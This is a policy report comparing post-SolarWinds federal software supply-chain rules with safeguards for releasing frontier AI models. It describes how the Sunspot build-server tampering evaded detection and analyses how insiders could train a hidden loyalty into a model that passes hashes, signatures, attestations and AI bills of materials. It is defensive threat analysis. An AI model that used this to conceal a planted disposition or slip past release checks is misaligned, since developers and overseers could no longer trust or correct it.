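# Government software supply-chain rules after SolarWinds as templates for AI model release

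## The SolarWinds compromise and the federal rules that followed

Software supply-chain rules are a buyer's requirements for how its suppliers build, test and document software. The United States government adopted a broad set of them after 2020, when Russian intelligence officers hid code in an update to a program from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter federal networks. Suppliers to the government had to follow secure-development practices, sign a statement that they did so, and be ready to list their products' components. In January 2026 the White House withdrew the government-wide signing requirement and let each agency decide whether to require a signed statement.

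AI companies have a related problem. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sells models whose inner workings its customers cannot read, and anyone who alters a model before release reaches every user at once. That person may well be an insider, someone whose job gives them authorised access to the developer's models or release process. An insider could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which is a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group. Whether rules for software suppliers would stop an insider, expose the change afterwards or deter the attempt depends a good deal on the kind of attack the rules were designed to address.

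### How the attack worked

SolarWinds sells Orion, network-monitoring software that federal agencies used widely. Two reports from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, give different dates for the start of the break-in. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) gives September 2019, while *Cybersecurity* (2022) gives a date as early as January 2019, based on a statement by SolarWinds' chief executive. Both identify the attacker as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service.

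In October 2019, SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers an update that contained the intruders' test code, according to Krebs on Security (2021), a news site on computer crime. By February 2020, the intruders were inserting a backdoor that investigators called Sunburst. A backdoor is a hidden program that lets someone control a computer from outside.

The intruders inserted the backdoor at an unusual point, during the build, when a server compiles the human-readable source code that programmers write into the program that customers install. They placed their own tool, Sunspot, on the build server. According to *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, Sunspot checked every second for a running copy of Microsoft's build tool. If it found one, it read the build tool's instructions from memory to see whether Orion was being built.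 If so, Sunspot replaced a single source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and then restored the original.

Much of this design served to hide the tampering from SolarWinds' own programmers, who would have investigated a failed build. Sunspot therefore replaced the source file only if it was the version its makers expected, and the makers wrapped their added code in instructions that silenced compiler warnings. They probably also built in a discreet way to stop the tool, since killing it halfway through a swap could have broken a build. Anyone who opened the source file before or after a build saw legitimate code.

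Sunspot checked the file using a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. If any bit of the file changes, the hash in practice changes too. Software companies also use hashes in digital signatures, which are cryptographic marks showing that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. SolarWinds signed the Orion updates with its own key, as it always did, and sent them out through its normal update process. The valid signatures correctly showed customers that the files came from SolarWinds and had not been changed on the way.

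The attackers tampered with the software before SolarWinds signed it. To catch this, customers would have needed reliable provenance, the record of where a component came from and how it was made. Here, that means evidence that the program they installed was built from the source code SolarWinds' programmers had written.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, but the attackers used the backdoor against far fewer. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had compromised at least nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies, as Fox (2021) reported for the Associated Press in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*. FireEye, a cybersecurity company, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the backdoor first went into Orion, and later told SolarWinds that Orion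 was compromised. On 13 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian agencies' networks, ordered those agencies to take protective steps.

### Executive Order 14028 and the chain it started

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after CISA's directive. Section 4 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), addresses the software supply chain because, according to its opening paragraph, commercial software often lacks "adequate controls to prevent tampering by malicious actors". The rest of the section assigns work to several offices in sequence.

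The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, went first. NIST's *Executive Order 14028, Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* describes its task as beginning with consultation of companies, universities and other agencies. The order gave NIST 180 days to publish preliminary guidelines and a further 90 days to issue guidance on specific practices, which put the last deadline in early February 2022. The required topics included:

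- separate environments for building software, strong authentication, encryption, and monitoring for attacks;
- automated tools to keep source code trustworthy and to find vulnerabilities;
- accurate records of provenance, with regular audits of the components and tools used in development;
- a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software;
- a statement by the supplier that it follows secure-development practices.

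Suppliers were also to give purchasers supporting evidence on several of these points on request. The central NIST document is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of recommended practices for building software securely.

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 30 days from NIST's guidance to start making agencies comply with it for the software they bought. OMB did this mainly through memorandum M-22-18 of September 2022. The memorandum required agencies to obtain a statement from each software provider that it complied with NIST's guidance, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling. OMB defined software broadly, to include operating systems, firmware, cloud services and products that merely contain software. A companion memorandum, M-23-16,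 clarified in 2023 that the requirement applied to the producer of the end product that an agency uses.

CISA and OMB released CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) on 11 March 2024, nearly three years after Biden's order. Suppliers sign the form to state that they follow selected SSDF practices.

In the last step, the agency could use the software if the producer had signed the form. If the producer could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product.

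The rules relied on government purchasing. Biden gave these instructions to federal officials, who decide what the government buys. Section 4 does not fine software companies or require them to hold a licence, so the penalty for failing its requirements is losing the government as a customer. Once the government had amended its purchasing regulations, agencies were to remove products that failed the requirements from a range of standing federal contracts. Agencies also had to bring older software into line or submit a plan for doing so, and contract renewals had to comply. Agencies could ask for waivers, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a limited time. The rules did not apply to companies that sold nothing to the government, directly or through another supplier.

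### What still stands

Biden signed a second cybersecurity order, Executive Order 14144, in the last days of his presidency. It set new requirements for attestations, Friedman (2025) reported on 16 January 2025 in *Biden cyber EO addresses security of software supply chains, government cyber initiatives*. Trump amended that order on 6 June 2025 to remove the requirement that suppliers submit their attestations to CISA for evaluation, but he did not change the 2021 order. In *Rapid Reaction*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, Leiserson (2025) considered his leaving the 2021 order unchanged the most significant feature of the June order, because the purchasing regulations still in preparation could change how the government buys software.

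Half a year later, on 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded M-22-18 and M-23-16, the operative part of the system, describing their processes as unproven and burdensome (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, and now of their hardware too. They may continue to use the attestation form and may contractually require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request, but no government-wide policy obliges them to do either.

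Executive Order 14028 itself survived this, and the Covington lawyers treated it as in force after the January memorandum was issued. Oddly, the order still instructs OMB to make agencies follow NIST's guidance when they buy software, but the memoranda through which OMB carried out that instruction are no longer in effect.

A permanent version was supposed to come through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchasing. In June 2025 Leiserson counted three pending FAR changes that would have made the secure-development requirements firmer.

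FAR Case 2023-002 would write the attestation into the regulation. The Federal Register's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists it as awaiting a proposal, expected in June 2026, and bases it on Biden's 2021 order and on two memoranda that OMB has since rescinded. In June 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed an overhaul of its supply-chain provisions, but software attestation does not appear to be part of it. *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the earlier rulemakings that the proposal absorbs, which concern Chinese telecommunications equipment, drones, TikTok and orders excluding particular suppliers. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) covers all three subparts of the proposal without mentioning software attestation. It explains that suppliers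 would establish that they are free of banned products through a "reasonable inquiry" into information they already hold, with no internal or outside audit required. As far as the published record shows, the separate attestation rule has not been formally withdrawn.

FAR Case 2021-017, which concerns the reporting of cyber incidents, has made more progress. The version proposed in October 2023 would also require SBOMs. Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army's Janus Program* (2026) reports that the government had moved the case to its final stage with a target of September 2026, and warns that the final text may differ from the proposal. Work on SBOMs has also continued outside this case. The first official minimum contents for an SBOM date from July 2021, and CISA and partner agencies from several countries revised them in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software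 Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2020 | CISA orders agencies to contain the SolarWinds compromise | GAO |
| 17 February 2021 | White House reports at least nine agencies and about 100 companies compromised | Fox |
| 12 May 2021 | Biden signs Executive Order 14028 | Federal Register |
| 12 July 2021 | First minimum elements for an SBOM | CISA |
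| February 2022 | Deadline for NIST's guidance on secure practices | Federal Register |
| September 2022 | OMB issues M-22-18, requiring agencies to obtain attestations | Inside Government Contracts |
| 2023 | OMB issues M-23-16, clarifying which producers must attest | Inside Government Contracts |
| 3 October 2023 | Proposed FAR rule on incident reporting | Federal Register |
| 11 March 2024 | CISA and OMB release the attestation form | CISA |
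| 16 January 2025 | Biden's second cybersecurity order, Executive Order 14144 | Friedman |
| 6 June 2025 | Trump amends Executive Order 14144 and leaves 14028 unchanged | Leiserson |
| 22 August 2025 | Draft revision of the SBOM minimum elements | CISA |
| 22 September 2025 | Regulatory agenda still lists the FAR attestation rule as pending | Federal Register |
| 23 January 2026 | OMB rescinds M-22-18 and M-23-16 | Vought |
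| 23 June 2026 | FAR Council proposes its overhaul of supply-chain provisions | Cassidy and colleagues |
| 29 July 2026 | Revised SBOM minimum elements | CISA |

### From a trained checkpoint to a deployed model

An AI model runs on ordinary software, but its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, rather than from code that a person wrote. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months. Along the way, the developer saves checkpoints, each a copy of the weights at one moment.

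The steps and paperwork between a checkpoint and its public release differ between companies, but the outline is fairly constant. Researchers train a promising checkpoint further, with example answers and feedback, until it behaves like a usable assistant, producing more checkpoints along the way. Staff then measure what a release candidate can do and test it for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, sometimes with help from outside testers. A bad result can send it back for more training. People with authority over releases review the results and approve the model or hold it back. Engineers convert the approved weights into a form that is cheaper to run, often by storing each number less precisely, and copy them to the servers that will answer users. They also add standing instructions and filters around the model. Most customers of a frontier developer then use the model over the internet and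 never hold the weights.

At each handover, the file the next team receives may be different from the one the previous team tested. To detect this, evaluators can record the hash of the checkpoint they tested, whoever approves the release can sign that hash, and engineers can compare it with the hash of the file they are about to deploy. The conversion step changes the file's hash, so somebody also has to record that the converted file came from the approved one. A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the weights will do. If somebody trained a hidden loyalty into the model before the evaluators received it, every later hash and signature check could still pass.

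### Three levels of insider

An insider can be a lone employee, a group that controls release, or the company's leadership, and a record that hinders one of these may not hinder another.

A lone employee, such as an engineer who can change training data or write to checkpoint storage, has to get the altered model past colleagues who would object if they knew. A group that controls release has a much easier time because its members might run the evaluations, hold the signing keys and approve the deployment, so they could produce false records that agree with each other. They would still have to deceive their superiors. The company's leadership has no superiors to deceive, and it can order the change, decide what the company writes down, and sign whatever statement a government asks for.

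The SolarWinds compromise was an attack by outsiders, not by any of these people, on a company with strong reasons to want the intruders found, and the federal rules fit that situation. Separate build environments, strong authentication and monitoring help a company that is trying to protect its own product. They should work reasonably well against the lone employee, who, like the Russian intruders, has to hide from the rest of the staff. They work badly against a group that controls release, because it may operate those tools, and worse against the leadership, which would be vouching for itself.

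The discovery of the compromise is the part most relevant to leadership. SolarWinds learned of the backdoor from FireEye, an outside company investigating a break-in on its own network. FireEye had a copy of the software to take apart, whereas a customer who can only send questions to a model over the internet has far less to examine.

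## What suppliers had to do and sign, and NIST's version for AI models

The attestation form is a few pages long and takes its requirements from the SSDF, which has 19 practices divided into 42 tasks. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) was the current edition when CISA released the form.

Each task comes with examples of how a company might carry it out, but none is compulsory. NIST describes the result and leaves the method to the company, so that firms of any size can use the same list. Companies also define terms such as "qualified person" and "well-secured" for themselves. Two suppliers can therefore do very different things under the same task, and it is hard to say that either has failed to carry it out.

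### The four groups of practices

- **Prepare the Organization (PO)** covers people, tools and working environments. Companies assign security roles, obtain senior management's commitment, and keep their development, build and test systems apart.
- **Protect the Software (PS)** covers tampering, theft and the records that a company keeps of each release.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW)** covers design, coding, review and testing.
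- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV)** covers finding flaws after release, fixing them and tracing their causes.

One PO example, reproducible builds, closely fits the SolarWinds attack. NIST suggests it under PO.3.2, a task about maintaining development tools. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. A second build of Orion on a clean machine would have produced a program without the Sunburst backdoor, so its hash would not have matched the original build's. Reading the source code, which NIST suggests under PW.7.2 as a way to find backdoors, would almost certainly not have revealed this one.

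### Protecting, verifying and archiving releases

Under PS.1.1, the only task in PS.1, companies should store all their code so that only authorised people, tools and services can reach it, each with no more access than they need (the principle of least privilege). Its examples include recording every change against an individual's account, signing each change cryptographically, and using hashes to protect files.

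Another example is to have the code's owner review and approve all changes that other people make. This is the closest the SSDF comes to requiring two people for a change, but it does not cover the owner's own changes, so an insider who owns the code could change it alone. Elsewhere NIST suggests making a group or team the owner of each project's code. Depending on how the company sets this up, team members might check one another's work, or any one of them might be able to change the code alone.

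PS.2.1 covers ways for customers to check that a release is genuine. A company might post hashes on a well-secured website, or sign its files with a certificate that customers' operating systems recognise. Neither method would have exposed Sunburst, because the malware was already in Orion when SolarWinds signed the software.

Under PS.3.1, a company archives the files of each release and the data needed to verify them. NIST suggests giving staff read-only access to the archive, and either signing the verification data or storing it separately from the release files. Under PS.3.2, the company collects, protects and shares provenance data for every component, for example in an SBOM.

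An archive lets an investigator compare what customers received with what the company meant to ship, though it can't stop anyone from altering a release. Storing the archive separately from the release helps against an insider, because someone who can rewrite both can make them match.

### The draft of version 1.2

Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, published a draft revision in December 2025. It responds to Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2025, and it leaves PS.1 to PS.3 as they were. The main additions are two practices:

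- PO.6, on continuous improvement, has three tasks. Companies update their development environments as threats change, adopt methods that prevent errors, and revisit earlier decisions about vulnerabilities.
- PS.4, on reliable updates, has four tasks. Companies test every release thoroughly, release updates in stages, give customers a way to return to the previous version, and keep the update system itself dependable.

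PS.4 is aimed more at faulty updates than at malicious ones. A staged release catches an update that crashes computers, because the first customers notice, but Sunburst caused no such obvious failure. One PO.6 example, keeping logs detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct security-related actions quickly, would be more useful against an insider. The draft also drops the appendix that matched the SSDF to Biden's 2021 order.

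The comment period closed at the end of January 2026, and NIST slides gave 31 March as the target for a final version. NIST appears to have missed that target. Its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, updated on 13 April 2026, still lists version 1.1 as the final edition.

### The attestation form, clause by clause

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions*, which NASA posted for its suppliers, include version 1.0 of the form. The attestation requirement covered software developed after 14 September 2022, the date of OMB's first memorandum, and older software that had since had a major version change. It also covered any product that its producer changes continuously, such as a cloud service.

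The signer states that the company "presently makes consistent use" of the practices in four numbered clauses, most of which contain qualifiers.

| Clause | What the company does | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Separates and protects each development and build environment | None |
| 1(b) | Logs, monitors and audits the trust relationships that govern access | "Regularly" |
| 1(c) | Enforces multi-factor authentication and conditional access | "In a manner that minimizes security risk" |
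| 1(d) | Documents and limits risky software products in those environments | "Consistent and reasonable steps" |
| 1(e) | Encrypts sensitive data, such as credentials | "To the extent practicable and based on risk" |
| 1(f) | Monitors operations continuously and responds to incidents | "As necessary" |
| 2 | Uses automated tools or similar processes to secure its own code and third-party components | "Good-faith effort" |
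| 3 | Maintains provenance for its own code and third-party components | "To the greatest extent feasible" |
| 4 | Checks for vulnerabilities continuously and before each release, has a process for dealing with them, and accepts reports from outside | "In a timely fashion", for dealing with reported flaws |

Clause 1 covers the environment where Sunspot operated. The trust relationships in 1(b) let one system accept users or instructions from another, and intruders use them to move around a network. All six parts of the clause make it harder to get in or to go unnoticed, but none limits what people who already have authorised access, including insiders, may do.

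Clause 2 commits suppliers to less than the form's appendix might suggest. The appendix matches each clause to SSDF tasks, and it lists PS.1.1 (least-privilege storage) and PS.2.1 (hashes and signatures for customers) beside clause 2. The clause itself mentions neither, and CISA provides the list only "for reference purposes".

Clause 3 is also narrower than its SSDF counterpart, PS.3.2, because it requires a company to maintain its provenance data but not to share them. An agency that received a signed form would know that the company kept provenance records to the greatest extent feasible, but it wouldn't see any of them.

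Clause 4 would catch programming mistakes better than deliberate flaws, because automated scanners look mostly for known kinds of flaw and can easily miss a malicious function written to look normal. The clause also includes a vulnerability disclosure programme, through which outside researchers report problems. This is the only part of the four clauses that involves people outside the company and its suppliers.

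The appendix links the form to 31 of the SSDF's 42 tasks. The other 11 include all of PO.2, which covers security roles, training and senior management's commitment, and all of PW.1. PW.1 includes threat modelling, in which a company works out how somebody might attack its product, so a supplier could sign the form without having considered its own staff as a threat.

### Who signs, and what the signature covers

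The supplier's chief executive signs, or delegates signing to an employee with authority to bind the company. The signature can cover the whole company, one product or a list of products. It also covers future versions of a named product until the supplier notifies the agencies that its practices no longer conform. Suppliers don't have to sign for each release, so a signature may be much older than the version an agency is using.

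The signer attests "to the best of my knowledge". If a company followed all four clauses, its chief executive could sign honestly even if malware like Sunspot was on the build server, provided nobody had found it. The form doesn't require the signer to investigate first, and CISA estimated that it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including gathering data.

These words offer less protection to a leader who knows that a practice has lapsed, and the form carries a warning that wilfully false information may violate a federal criminal statute. But a leader who orders a hidden change might not need to lie, because the form covers how a company develops software and the signer does not state that the product is free of hidden functions. If staff made the change in a secure environment, recorded it and ran the usual scans, all four clauses could arguably still be true.

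Instead of signing the attestation, a supplier can attach an outside assessment that covers every element of the form. The assessor must be certified by FedRAMP, the government's programme for vetting cloud services, or approved in writing by an agency official. This is the only option in the form that has an outsider examine the company's practices. It is optional, and it may leave the agency without a personal statement from anyone in charge at the company. The agency must also make sure that nobody posts the assessment publicly.

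Suppliers that could not attest to every practice could keep selling while the agency sought an extension or waiver from OMB. They had to identify the missing practices, document what they did to reduce the risk, and submit a plan of action and milestones, a dated list of remedies.

The form excludes four kinds of software:

- software that federal agencies develop themselves;
- open-source software that an agency obtains freely and directly;
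- third-party components, whether open-source or proprietary, inside the product that the agency uses;
- software that is publicly available and free to obtain.

Suppliers attest only for code they wrote, not for the components they use, but clauses 2 and 3 still commit them to managing those components and recording where each came from.

Several things that would help against an insider are missing from the form. A supplier that signs it does not have to:

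- attach evidence for any of its statements;
- provide an SBOM;
- give the hash of the release that the agency will run;
- have a second person approve a change or a release;
- tell the agency about a security incident, unless the company has stopped following the practices.

Agencies could add requirements of their own in an addendum, so a buyer that wanted a second approver could have asked for one.

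### NIST's profile for AI models

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, July 2024) adapts the SSDF to AI. NIST calls this kind of adaptation a community profile and published it as SP 800-218A. "Dual-use foundation model" was the Biden administration's term for a powerful general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks, so the profile clearly covers frontier developers.

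The profile covers a model's development, from data collection through training and fine-tuning to evaluation, and its integration into other software. It does not cover deployment or operation, so it leaves out much of what happens after approval, including copying weights to the servers that handle users' requests.

NIST's version for AI models keeps the SSDF's tasks, adds several new ones, and gives each a priority of high, medium or low. Under most tasks, NIST adds recommendations (marked R) for what a company should do and considerations (marked C) for what it should think about doing. Companies may adapt or omit any of them.

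**Access to weights and reward models.** NIST extends PS.1.1 from code to the parts of an AI model. Recommendation R3 calls for companies to store reward models separately from AI models and data. A reward model scores another model's answers during training and so steers what that model learns. An insider who altered the reward model could make normal training produce a hidden loyalty in the other model without editing its weights directly. Separate storage does little to prevent this unless different people control write access to the two stores.

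Under R4, companies permit only indirect access to weights. For example, staff might send questions to a model or submit training jobs through an internal tool, without being able to open, copy or edit the weights file. NIST also suggests considering a ban on all human access to the weights. These measures work well against theft and direct editing, but an engineer with permission to run training jobs can still alter the model, because training changes the weights.

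Monitoring has to cover that route, and under PO.5.1 NIST recommends continuously monitoring training activity and changes in the model registry, the company's catalogue of its models and their versions. If every change has to pass through a monitored system, an employee acting alone has to disguise an unauthorized change as legitimate work.

PS.1.3 is a new task for protecting weights and configuration settings from unauthorised access and modification. Under R4, companies adopt extra security measures in proportion to the risk, "such as encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorization, and air-gapped environments". Multi-party authorisation requires at least two people to approve an action, and an air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks.

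Multi-party authorisation is probably the profile's most useful measure against an employee acting alone, but NIST lists it as just one of several examples, so a company could follow R4 using only encryption and hashes. NIST also doesn't specify which actions need several approvers. Requiring them for copying weights would protect against theft, but guarding against a hidden loyalty means requiring them for starting training runs, changing the training data and approving releases.

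PS.2.1 carries over the idea of letting customers verify what they receive. Companies provide hashes or signatures for a model and its components, and signatures for changes to the model. Customers who download the weights can check them this way, but someone who uses a model over the internet has no file to check and has to trust the developer to run the version it signed.

**Records of training.** Under PS.3, companies document the entire training process, record why they selected a model, and track the provenance of the model and the tools that built it. Under PW.3, a new practice, they check training data for signs of poisoning (the planting of harmful examples) and record which data have no known origin.

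Booth and colleagues acknowledge that these records will have gaps. Ordinary version control works for the source code around a model, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and it is hard to track everything that went into them. There is also no practical equivalent of the reproducible build, because repeating a frontier training run would cost roughly as much as the original and would probably not produce identical weights.

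NIST rates access control and the protection of weights as high priority, hashes and signatures for customers as medium, and the archive of each release as low. These ratings make sense if the main danger is an outsider stealing or swapping a file, but they suit insider threats less well. If an insider trained a loyalty into the model before anyone computed a hash, the archived training records may be the best evidence an investigator has. NIST notes elsewhere in the profile that reviewing training data after the fact can help identify a problem's cause, yet it lists keeping the data only as a consideration.

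**Review and testing.** In version 1.1 of the SSDF, task PW.2.1 calls for review of a product's design by a qualified person who did not work on it "and/or" by an automated process. The AI profile changes "and/or" to "and", so automated review alone is no longer enough. The task applies to the software's design and does not cover approval of a finished model.

NIST also recommends scanning all AI models for backdoors, testing them again after retraining, and auditing them periodically. The value of these checks depends on whether they can find a disposition that someone has tried to hide. According to the profile's introduction, some models may be so complex that they are hard to inspect thoroughly.

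### The profile's status

NIST wrote the profile because Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI, required a companion to the SSDF. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the profile is still in place. Its legal basis remains because NIST issued it under its standing authority from a 2014 law on federal information security.

The visible change is in how NIST presents the profile. NIST (2025) described it as supporting Executive Order 14110 in an earlier version of its project page. NIST omits this from the April 2026 version but still describes the profile as finalised, and also lists it as final in a publication list.

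NIST's AI profile has always been voluntary for companies. CISA released the attestation form four months before the profile, and the form covers only the general SSDF, so a supplier that signs it makes no promise about reward models or access to weights. The profile also doesn't contain a release attestation, meaning a signed statement by an AI developer about how a released model was built, tested and approved. NIST leaves buyers and developers to agree by contract on who is responsible for each task and how they will attest to it.

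### Which provisions bear on which insider

The table rates how much each provision would hinder, expose or deter an insider if a company followed it in full. The ratings are judgements based on the wording of the three documents. The ratings for the SSDF and the form assume that the company applies the same practices to its models as to its code.

| Provision | Lone employee | Group that controls release | Leadership |
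|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF PS.1.1: least-privilege storage, with changes logged to individual accounts | Strong: blocks access or shows who made the change | Some, if people outside the group keep the logs | Little: leaders decide who has access |
| SSDF PS.1.1 (example): code owner approves other people's changes | Strong, unless the employee is the owner | Little: members may be the owners | Little: leaders choose the owners |
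| SSDF PS.2.1: hashes and signatures for customers | Some: exposes a swap made after signing | Little: members may hold the keys | None |
| SSDF PS.3.1 and PS.3.2: archived releases and provenance | Some: helps a later investigation | Some, if the group can't rewrite the archive | Little, if only the company holds the archive |
| Form, clause 1: secure build environments | Some: monitoring may reveal unusual activity | Little: members may run the monitoring | Little |
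| Form, clauses 2 and 3: trusted source code and provenance | Some: leaves a trail inside the company | Little: members may write the records | Little: the agency doesn't see the records |
| Form, clause 4: vulnerability checks | Little: scanners can miss deliberate changes | Little | Little |
| Form: signature of the chief executive or a designee | Little | Little: the signer may not know | Some: deters a knowingly false statement about practices |
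| Form: outside assessment (optional) | Some: shows whether controls exist | Some | Some: an outsider looks, but at practices and not the product |
| AI profile PS.1.1, R3: reward models stored separately | Some: may require access to two stores | Little | Little |
| AI profile PS.1.1, R4: indirect access to weights | Strong against direct edits, weak against training jobs | Little | Little |
| AI profile PO.5.1, R4: monitoring of training and model changes | Strong: the change has to pass as legitimate work | Some, if people outside the group do the monitoring | Little |
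| AI profile PS.1.3, R4 (example): multi-party authorisation | Strong, if it covers training and release | Little, if all the approvers belong to the group | Some: more people have to go along |
| AI profile PS.2.1, R2: signed model changes | Some: links each change to a key | Little: members may hold the keys | Little |
| AI profile PW.7.2, R1 and RV.1.2, R3: backdoor scans and periodic audits | Some, if the tests can find a hidden disposition | Little, if the group runs the tests | Little, unless the auditor is independent |

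## What a bill of materials lists, for software and for AI models

The attestation form covers a company's general practices, whereas a software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the names and versions of the parts in a single release. An insider who altered that release might therefore leave a trace in its SBOM. How likely that is depends on which fields the SBOM has, who fills them in, and when.

### Finding a vulnerable component

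Most programs contain code that other people wrote, especially free open-source libraries, and those libraries contain further libraries. When researchers find a flaw in one of them, the organisations that use products containing that library often don't know they are affected.

Suppose the flaw is in version 2.3 of a library that opens image files. A hospital with an SBOM for each product it uses can search the SBOMs for the library's name and version in minutes. It then has to find out whether the flaw matters in each product it finds, because a program can include a library and never run the faulty part. Suppliers can answer that in a separate machine-readable notice called a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange).

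The Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) describes finding known vulnerabilities as the main security use of SBOMs. Buyers also use SBOMs to keep inventories and check licences.

A bill of materials works best when the supplier wants it to be right. Even an accurate SBOM would probably not have exposed Sunburst. The attackers altered one of SolarWinds' own source files and had no need to add a library, so Orion's list of components could have been identical with and without the backdoor.

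### From seven fields to seventeen

The 2021 document set seven minimum fields. CISA and its partner agencies revised all seven in July 2026 and added ten.

| What the fields describe | Fields in 2021 | Fields added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each component | Supplier name, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |
| The SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, format name, format version, generation context, tool name, tool version, SBOM version |

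The dependency relationship shows which components contain which others. The term "supplier" became "producer" in 2026 because people had used "supplier" for distributors as well as for the company that made the component.

Hashes and signatures were only recommendations in 2021. The Department of Commerce explained that a buyer could check whether anyone had altered a component by comparing its hash with that of a known, trusted version. The buyer needs to get the trusted hash from a source other than the suspect SBOM.

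The company that made the software often writes and signs its SBOM. The signature is still valid if the company leaves out a component, by accident or on purpose.

Generation context records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build. For Orion, an SBOM made from the source code before the build would have described a clean program. One made after the build would have contained the hash of the compiled program with the backdoor in it, so the hash would have matched what customers received.

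The agencies also changed several of the practices that go with the fields:

- In 2021 an SBOM had to list at least the top-level components. It should now list every component, including those inside other components.
- Authors had to mark gaps in the 2021 version too, but they must now distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding. Buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.
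- The Department of Commerce asked buyers to tolerate honest mistakes. CISA and its partners dropped that request in favour of prompt corrections, on the grounds that better tools now let recipients expect accurate data.

Even so, the 2026 document excludes methods for verifying an SBOM's accuracy, coverage or completeness from its scope. CISA and its partners suggest that buyers look for missing components with other sources, such as tools that analyse a compiled program. These tools need a copy of the program, which customers of a cloud service don't have. In 2021, the Department of Commerce recommended that cloud providers simply state that they keep an SBOM internally. The 2026 document applies to cloud services but leaves the details to later work, including how often to deliver an SBOM for a product that changes constantly.

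The 2026 text also applies to AI software, but it adds no fields for models or training data. It lets authors exclude files that are not code, which could arguably include weights files. CISA and its partners refer readers to separate guidance for AI-specific fields.

### The G7's list for AI

This report uses "AI BOM" to mean an SBOM extended to models, datasets and training. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries wrote guidance on AI BOMs with the European Commission and published it on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. An AI BOM has much the same purpose as an ordinary SBOM. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's agency, ANSSI, expects an AI BOM to shorten the response to vulnerabilities and security breaches.

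The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts 50 elements into seven clusters, to be used on top of the general SBOM fields.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AI BOM itself: its author, signature, version, date and the tool that made it |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole product: its components, the flow of data between them, its use of customers' data and its intended application |
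| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, description, architecture, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's name, content, hash, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security contact file and known vulnerabilities |
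| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The model hash is the element most obviously useful against tampering, but the guidance lets the author hash "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". A developer could therefore enter the hash of a configuration file, which would stay the same even if the weights changed. A buyer who cares about tampering should ask for the hash of the weights.

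Lineage belongs in the model description and has no element of its own. There, the developer names any earlier model that it fine-tuned or used for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If researchers later find that the earlier model is compromised, its descendants are easy to trace. Lineage is less useful when the tampering happens in the last stage of training, because the parent model is unchanged.

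For training properties, the developer describes the kinds of training it used, such as supervised learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model. It can instead link to other documentation. The element does not call for a list of training runs, the people who started them or the reward models used. An unapproved fine-tuning run by one engineer would fit under the same heading as the approved runs.

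Dataset provenance is more detailed, covering where the data came from, how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled it, who created the dataset and how any synthetic data was generated. A complete entry would help an investigator who suspected that somebody had planted examples in the training data. Each listed dataset also has a hash, so later changes to it can be detected. But the simplest way for an insider to hide an extra dataset is to leave it off the list.

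The security controls entry covers protections such as encryption, role-based access, input and output filters, and measures to curate training data. This part of the AI BOM resembles the attestation form because the developer is describing its own practices. A developer can truthfully list role-based access even if an engineer with the right role has misused that access.

The G7 agencies say the elements are not mandatory and warn that an AI BOM "by itself is not sufficient" to improve supply-chain security. They recommend connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Those tools are good at matching listed components to known flaws, but they have no record of a change that only the insider knows about.

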